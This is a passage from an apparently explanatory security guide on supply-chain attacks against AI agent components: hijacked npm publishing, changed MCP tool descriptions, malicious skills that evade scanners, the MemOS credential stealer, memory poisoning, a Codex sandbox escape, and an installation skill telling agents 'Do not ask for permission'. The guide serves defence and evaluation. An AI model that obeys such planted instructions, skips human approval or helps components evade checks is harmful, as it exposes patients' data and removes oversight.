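In October 2026, Bloom disclosed a flaw that let an attacker publish new versions of someone else's npm package without stealing a password or token. The attack worked because npm identified the trusted GitHub repository by its name, which can pass to a different owner.

Suppose a maintainer registers the repository lee/pdf-reader as the trusted publisher of a package, then renames the GitHub account. An attacker claims the old name, creates a repository called pdf-reader and adds a workflow with the expected filename. GitHub correctly confirms that the workflow belongs to lee/pdf-reader, and npm lets it publish the package.

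GitHub also assigns each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm didn't check that number. The malicious release would have a valid attestation. A user who compared the repository's name with the registered one would find a match, because the attacker had taken over that name.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) includes a condition missing from Zorz's report. The flaw affected a package only if nobody had yet published it from the trusted repository, because npm started checking the permanent number after the first successful release. A package could be exposed if, for example, its maintainer had set up trusted publishing but kept using an old token.

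GitHub, which owns npm, received Bloom's report on June 6 and announced a fix on October 2. A trusted publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

The danger of reused names was already known. In April, GitHub (2026) had added permanent numbers to the part of its identity tokens that cloud services check, because otherwise someone who took over an old name could inherit the previous owner's access. Abandoned publisher names on Hugging Face created a similar risk. Pinning by hash would have protected users in both cases.

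npm has tightened other rules as well. GitHub now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, which gives the real owner time to react to a takeover. Version 12 of npm turns off installation scripts by default. Maintainers can also choose staged publishing, which holds a new version until a person approves it with a second login factor. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), they can approve it only after a malware scan has finished. Staged publishing could stop a hijacked build from releasing malware by itself, but it protects only the packages whose maintainers turn it on.

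### Checking tools after approval

The clinic can also use hashes to detect changes in tool descriptions. When a staff member approves an MCP tool, the agent program stores a hash of the tool's name, description and input format. It recalculates the hash each time it connects. If the result differs, it blocks the tool and shows someone the old and new text side by side.

This would catch the changed descriptions in the tests by Kan and colleagues. It wouldn't catch their more successful attack, which changed only the code, because every description hash would still match.

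The clinic can also hash the code and packages of any tool it runs on its own machines. Kan and colleagues recommend tying permission to the exact code that somebody examined, so that any change cancels the approval. But with a remote server, the clinic sees only the descriptions and replies, and a malicious server can keep both looking normal while it copies the data it receives. For sensitive work, running a pinned copy of the server locally is safer, if the publisher offers one.

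The MCP specification leaves most of this checking to the developers of agent programs. The November 2025 version lets servers announce that their tools have changed, and it recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call. It doesn't require programs to hash tool descriptions or ask for approval again after a change. Kan and colleagues mention a proposal called ETDI that would add signatures and version tracking to tool definitions. A signature would show who wrote a description, but not whether the tool behaves as described.

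The official MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name. This makes impersonation harder, but the registry leaves code scanning to package registries and other services. Skill registries vary in their security checks. Qu and colleagues report that one marketplace, SkillsMP, lists more than 631,000 skills and requires no security review. ClawHub now displays results from three scanners.

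### How accurate are skill scanners?

The simplest scanners compare components with published lists of known malware, so they miss malware that hasn't been listed yet. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious npm packages, some of which had no published warning.

Other scanners analyse the content, and their measured accuracy on skills depends heavily on the test. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,740 skills from public collections for *MaliciousSkillBench*, then tested the scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from collections they had set aside. The table also includes results from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which introduced the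 scanner SkillFortify.

| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, counting any alert | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco with a language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 8% |
| Cisco, counting only serious alerts | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
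| SkillFortify | SkillFortify's own paper | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillFortify | Wang and colleagues | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 0.6% |

Cisco's scanner caught nearly everything in one study and almost nothing in another, mainly because the two teams used it differently. Truong-Le and colleagues scanned complete skills and counted any alert. Wang and colleagues scanned only the main instruction text, without the accompanying scripts, and ignored less serious alerts. Their 2.5% detection rate therefore probably understates how well the scanner works on a complete skill.

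SkillFortify flagged none of the 270 harmless skills in its own test, but those skills were generated to contain nothing malicious. The paper acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test, since many legitimately run programs and use the internet.

The system by Truong-Le and colleagues has the best balance between detection and false alarms in the table. It runs each skill in an isolated environment, then gives a language model the skill's text, a record of the run and alerts from simpler scanners. With the text alone, the model caught 68% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. Adding the record of the run raised detection to 79% and cut false alarms to five. Adding the scanners' alerts as well raised detection to 85%.

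However, the researchers developed and tested the system on skills from the same three sources, which can make a detector look better than it is. A simple word-based detector trained by Wang and colleagues flagged 9% of harmless skills in a test that mixed all the collections, but 62% in collections that were not in its training data.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces many false warnings when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 3% are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills but also flags 5% of the harmless ones would correctly flag 270 skills and wrongly flag 485, so about 64% of its warnings would be false.

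| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Harmless | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

$$\frac{270}{270+485}\approx 36\%$$

so almost two out of three warnings are false. The scan is still useful, because only about 0.3% of the skills that pass are malicious, compared with 3% before.

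With the accuracy that Truong-Le and colleagues measured for their own system, the scan would catch 255 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 810 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, counting any alert, would catch about 274 malicious skills but wrongly flag more than 5,300 harmless ones. These projections are rough because five false alarms among 60 harmless skills are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 4% to 18%.

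Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem, because they rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 81.9% of the skills flagged by at least one of ClawHub's three scanners were flagged by only one. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners checked 27,111 skills from another marketplace and agreed on flagging 33. A team will lose many harmless skills if it blocks everything that any scanner flags, and will block almost nothing if it waits for all the scanners to agree.

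*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two experienced reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which needed closer review. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged, with the sample weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills. The reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not only malice, so these percentages don't show how much malware the scanners missed.

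Attackers can also write skills to evade scanners. The two scanners that Liu and colleagues tested caught up to 99.8% of skills with explicit attacks, but none of the team's original prose-only skills. Static analysis, which examines a skill without running it, caught 90.7% of the skills that Qu and colleagues created with harmful code hidden in examples, but 2.5% got past both the analysis and the language model's own safeguards. The 0.3% in the example above may therefore include the most carefully disguised skills.

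### Review by a person

A human reviewer can catch what a scanner misses by asking whether a component needs what it requests. A skill for drafting referral letters has no reason to send the computer's settings to an outside server, even if its instructions describe this as a company rule. For an update, the reviewer can focus on the changes, especially any new internet addresses, packages or access to passwords.

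The clinic can't assume other users have already done this. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments, and that 85% of the skills they could read contained signs of sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using passwords. Most of those abilities are probably legitimate, but someone still has to judge whether each one is.

At ten minutes each, the 755 flagged skills in the example would take about 126 hours to review. This is a lot for a volunteer-run registry, but a clinic with 20 skills could read all of them in an afternoon. The clinic should start with components that can reach patient notes, the vector database or passwords.

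Code is harder to review than prose, but a language model can help if the code is readable. In tests by Kan and colleagues, an automated reviewer rejected 98.3% of readable malicious updates. When the researchers scrambled the code with a tool that companies use to protect their software, the malicious updates passed review and succeeded in 85% of tasks. The clinic could refuse any tool whose code it can't read. SkillSpector in effect applied this rule in the same study, rejecting all three scrambled malicious updates but also all 20 scrambled legitimate ones.

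Kan and colleagues also ran updates in an isolated environment before approving them. This caught all 30 malicious runs and flagged none of the 30 harmless ones, even when the code was scrambled. But another malicious update behaved normally during the check and attacked only after it was in ordinary use.

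## What limits the damage once a component is compromised?

A malicious component that passes every check runs with whatever access the clinic has given it. The remaining defences restrict that access or what an attacker can do with anything the component steals.

### The MemOS compromise

MemOS is an open-source framework from MemTensor that lets agents save information and recall it in later sessions. On September 23, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of its npm plugin for connecting to OpenClaw (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) and its Python package MemoryOS (2.0.34).

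The malicious versions were uploaded between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, according to *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). The security company Socket published an analysis, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), at 09:16. PyPI soon quarantined its package, but npm still offered the malicious versions when The Hacker News published *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) later that day. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reported that npm no longer offered them by September 28.

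SafeDep found that the attacker had changed MemTensor's automated release process to hand over the publishing tokens. The changes came through a maintainer's GitHub account, but how the attacker got write access is unconfirmed.

The malware, sckit, ran when OpenClaw started, when the plugin recalled a memory, or when a program imported the Python package. Turning off npm's installation scripts therefore didn't stop it. It looked for up to 13 kinds of credentials, including AWS, GitHub and Hugging Face keys and database connection strings. It could also take commands from the attacker's server and use stolen tokens to publish infected packages. Aikido found no sign that it had spread beyond the two MemTensor packages.

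The plugin normally finds relevant memories before the agent processes a prompt. A memory service usually does this by embedding the prompt and looking for similar entries. At each recall, the plugin also passed the prompt's text to sckit. If the clinic had used the plugin, the malware would have received a nurse's question about Maria Keller before any model had embedded it. The attacker wouldn't have needed inversion, and noise, rotation or encrypted search wouldn't have helped, because the clinic would have applied them after the malware had the text.

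The lists of stolen data in these reports contain only credentials, so the prompts may never have left the victims' machines.

### From a stolen database key to the notes

A stolen connection string would give the attacker another way to reach the clinic's notes. They could log in to the vector database from their own computer, export every embedding and invert the embeddings there. Suppose the database holds a million embeddings of 1,536 numbers, the size that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces, at four bytes per number:

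$$1{,}000{,}000\times 1{,}536\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 6.1\ \text{GB}$$

At 100 megabits per second, the export would take about eight minutes. It would transfer as much data as roughly 300,000 ordinary searches, if each search returns ten chunks of about 2 kB. A 500 MB transfer limit would stop it after 40 seconds, when the attacker would have about 81,000 embeddings.

An attacker could stay below such a limit by exporting slowly. At 100 MB a day, the whole export would take two months. An attacker interested in 100 particular patients, with 20 chunks each, would need only about 12 MB. The clinic's assistant never needs raw embeddings, so a better alarm goes off whenever anything other than the backup job exports even one.

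If the database also holds the text, copying that is even quicker, since it takes up only about 2 GB.

| Step in the attack | What can stop it | How the attacker may still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Malware reads the database key | A sandbox that doesn't contain the key | The component needs the key for its normal work |
| Malware sends the key out | A list of permitted network destinations | The malware uses a permitted service, such as GitHub |
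| Attacker logs in from elsewhere | A short-lived key, or a database that accepts connections only from the clinic | The attacker acts quickly or works through the infected machine |
| Attacker exports the embeddings | A key that allows searches but not exports | The attacker copies text through many searches |
| Attacker inverts the embeddings | Encryption or rotation, with the key on another machine | The attacker steals that key too |

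Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack at another. A firewall, for example, can't detect a false memory. The clinic therefore needs several of these controls, even if each works as intended.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files, processes and network connections its owner has allowed. sckit searched the user's home directory and the settings of running processes. In a sandbox made only for the memory plugin, sckit would have found the plugin's own settings and little else. But a sandbox can't hide the data a component needs to do its job, which for a memory plugin includes the prompts.

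Sandboxes can also have flaws. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an escape from a sandbox in an automated workflow of OpenAI's Codex project and a route towards tampering with Codex's next release.

A list of permitted destinations blocks connections to every other address. sckit sent stolen data to a domain the attacker controlled, and the agent-framework malware used webhook.site. The clinic's assistant has no reason to contact either, so a list would have blocked both. The clinic should enforce the list on a firewall or another separate system, since malware with enough access to a machine can change that machine's own rules.

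Such a list is less useful against malware that sends data through a service the victim needs. StepSecurity describes a campaign that used GitHub for this, and most build servers have to reach GitHub. The clinic could give its build server and its assistant separate lists, because the assistant doesn't need GitHub once it's running. Data could still leave through the messaging tool, since it exists to send text to other people.

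### Credentials and database rights

Many of these attacks are mainly attempts to steal credentials. Trend Micro found that this was the only objective in every confirmed wave of attacks by a group called TeamPCP.

Short-lived credentials limit how long such an attacker can use what they steal. A key that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who buys it a week later. But the export above would take little more than half that time, and malware that is still running can often request a new key. According to Phoenix Security, a worm called IronWorm used a build machine's freshly issued identity token to publish infected packages. Short lifetimes therefore help most after the clinic has removed the malware.

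What a key allows matters as much as how long it lasts. The clinic can divide the rights to its vector database among three accounts:

- The assistant can search, but can't add entries or read raw embeddings.
- The indexing software can add and replace entries, but can't export them.
- The backup job can export, but only to the backup server and only at a set time.

If a database doesn't support these separate rights, the clinic can put a small service in front of it that holds the real key and accepts only permitted requests.

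With the assistant's key, an attacker could still read notes by searching. If each search returns the text of ten chunks, copying a million chunks would take at least 100,000 searches, and more in practice because the results would overlap. A clinic whose staff make a few hundred searches a day could easily detect or block that many. A single search for one patient's name would be hard to detect, so the clinic still needs to restrict searches by user.

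The separation also protects the contents of the database. If malware steals the assistant's key, the attacker can't use it to plant a document that later steers the agent.

### Approval that the model can't skip

A person should approve serious actions, such as messaging somebody outside the clinic or deleting records, before the system takes them. The program around the model has to enforce this, because text the model reads can cause it to skip the approval step.

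Months before the attack, MemOS's official installation skill told agents "Do not ask for permission" and stated that the user had already authorised every step, according to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *memos-local* (2026), an April audit. Socket's *memos-local* (2026), an audit published six days before the compromise, judged the skill to be over-trusting automation rather than clear malware. An agent that treated those instructions as approval would have skipped the check even without an attacker.

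*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a gate that applies fixed rules to each privileged action an agent proposes. Together with a sandbox, the gate cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%. The sandbox accounted for a substantial part of that reduction, so a clinic that installed only the gate should expect a smaller one. The gate wrongly denied 20.4% of legitimate actions by the initial count and 11.1% after a review of each case. Even at the lower rate, staff would regularly have to ask someone to unblock their work.

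Relying on a prompt had the opposite problem. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5 stopped only one of 30 legitimate actions but let through 53 of 59 attempts to bypass the rules. The two experiments used different cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The hosted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, while the fixed rules had no model costs. However, fixed rules can only cover actions that somebody has listed in advance.

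### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Approval catches a bad action at the last moment. Some newer designs try to prevent untrusted text from proposing one. The best known is CaMeL, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to send Keller's new appointment time to Dr Lind:

1. A planning model sees the nurse's request but none of the retrieved text. It writes a short program that finds the appointment, extracts the time and sends it to Dr Lind.
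2. A separate model reads the calendar entry and extracts the time. This model can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks the clinic's rules before every tool call.

If the calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email Keller's notes to a stranger, nothing happens because the program has no such step, though the entry can still supply a false appointment time.

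Some defences are weak against false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading values instead of commands, which succeeded in 49.1% of cases without a defence. Separating the two models reduced this only to 25.0%, because the attacks could cause the reading model to extract the wrong value. Adding CaMeL's normal rules reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%, because the software did not properly track which extracted values were untrusted. A stricter version that did so stopped every attack. According to the paper, writing complete rules for a real organisation is much harder than for a test.

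Strict tracking also blocks legitimate work. If the nurse asks the assistant to message the specialist named in a referral letter, the interpreter may refuse because the recipient's name comes from an untrusted document. *SPA* (2026) measured this effect with AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested another design on several benchmarks, including ASB and AgentLeak.

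| Design | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA without tracking | AgentDojo | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| SPA with tracking | AgentDojo | 0% | 29.0% |
| SecureClaw | ASB | 0% | 88.9% (under attack) |
| SecureClaw | AgentLeak | 3.2% | 74.6% (under attack) |

In SPA, tracking prevented four successful attacks out of 949 but almost halved the number of completed tasks. About 53% of runs stopped at a check, typically because the plan used untrusted text to fill in a detail of a sensitive action. That looks like a poor trade, though the AgentDojo benchmark probably understates the benefit. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out because leading models now resist its attacks even without a defence.

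*APPA* used harder tests. Its comparison versions with open policies completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks but let 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeed, while the protected version stopped every attack. The protected version lets an agent try a permitted alternative after a blocked step. *SecureClaw* likewise found that letting the agent continue safely raised task completion. A blocked action therefore doesn't have to end the task, which may explain why some designs reduce task completion much less than SPA does.

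SecureClaw also gives the agent reference numbers in place of sensitive text, and a separate program fills in the text when it carries out an approved action. This addresses part of the MemOS problem because a malicious plugin inside the agent would see a reference number instead of a patient note, though it would still see whatever the nurse had typed.

Plan-first designs also need tool descriptions that specify the output format, because the planner writes code to read a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks omitted the format, and that the agents performed reasonably only once it was added. The paper describes adding it as a modest, one-time job.

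But more detailed descriptions don't make a component trustworthy. The planner relies on them, so a poisoned description could corrupt the plan. These designs also can't stop malicious code inside a tool from misusing the data it receives. They work best against hostile documents, so the clinic still needs sandboxes and restricted keys for hostile components.

A test of outside controls shouldn't depend on the model's own judgement if the model may be compromised. In 609 cases, *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that only the outside controls can stop it. Some of these calls achieved nothing even without a defence, because the agent hadn't yet fetched the data they needed.

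### After a breach

Recent malware has made it risky to follow the usual advice and revoke stolen credentials at once. On October 8, 2026, an attacker compromised the npm package tensorlake with a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that this variant deletes the user's home directory if somebody revokes the GitHub tokens it has stolen. OffSeq's *Malicious code in mem8 (PyPI)*, a machine-generated analysis, describes a similar trigger in another package. Neither source is strong, but taking precautions before revoking tokens takes little effort.

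The clinic should disconnect the infected machine, stop it and copy its disk before changing any GitHub token. It has to do this within minutes, because the stolen keys work until somebody revokes them. The reported triggers involve only GitHub tokens, so the clinic can block the database key immediately.

SafeDep advises replacing every key and token that the infected system could reach, and checking code repositories for unexpected automated workflows. The clinic should do this from a clean machine and rebuild the infected one before giving it any new keys, because the malware could steal those too. It should also revoke the old keys, since issuing new ones doesn't necessarily disable them.

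**Checking memory and the index** helps limit the damage, because an attacker who could write to either may have left instructions that remain after the malware is removed. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success through queries alone. Training a model to resist such attacks doesn't fully prevent them. Antipov's *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (2026) describes an email attack in which a model trained to ignore outside instructions still stored false information in 49% of cases. Warning labels also help only partly. Agentic AI Foundation's *Your Agent’s Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* reports that telling an agent its stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

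The index is easier to check than the agent's memory. The clinic can compare each chunk with the document it came from, remove any chunk that has no source, or rebuild the whole index from the original notes. An agent's memories often have no original to compare against, so the safest course is to restore a copy from before the compromise and have a person review anything the agent has saved since.

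**The clinic should treat leaked embeddings as leaked documents.** It should work out whose notes the thief copied and assess the harm as if the thief could read them. An estimate based on what today's attacks can recover would be too optimistic, because the thief can keep the embeddings until better attacks appear. Article 33 of the GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, an organisation may not have to inform the affected people if the stolen data is unintelligible to the thief, for instance because it is encrypted. Ordinary embeddings are a weak basis for that exception because researchers have recovered so much text from them.

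Re-embedding the notes with a new model doesn't undo the leak, because the thief still has the old embeddings and can invert them using the old model. If the provider shuts down the old model, attacks that need to query it stop working, but the thief can still use an inversion network trained beforehand. Re-embedding can make the leak worse if the thief still has access, because a second embedding of the same note reveals more about it. It's worth doing when the thief has also stolen a rotation key, because rebuilding the index with a new key protects the clinic against the next theft.
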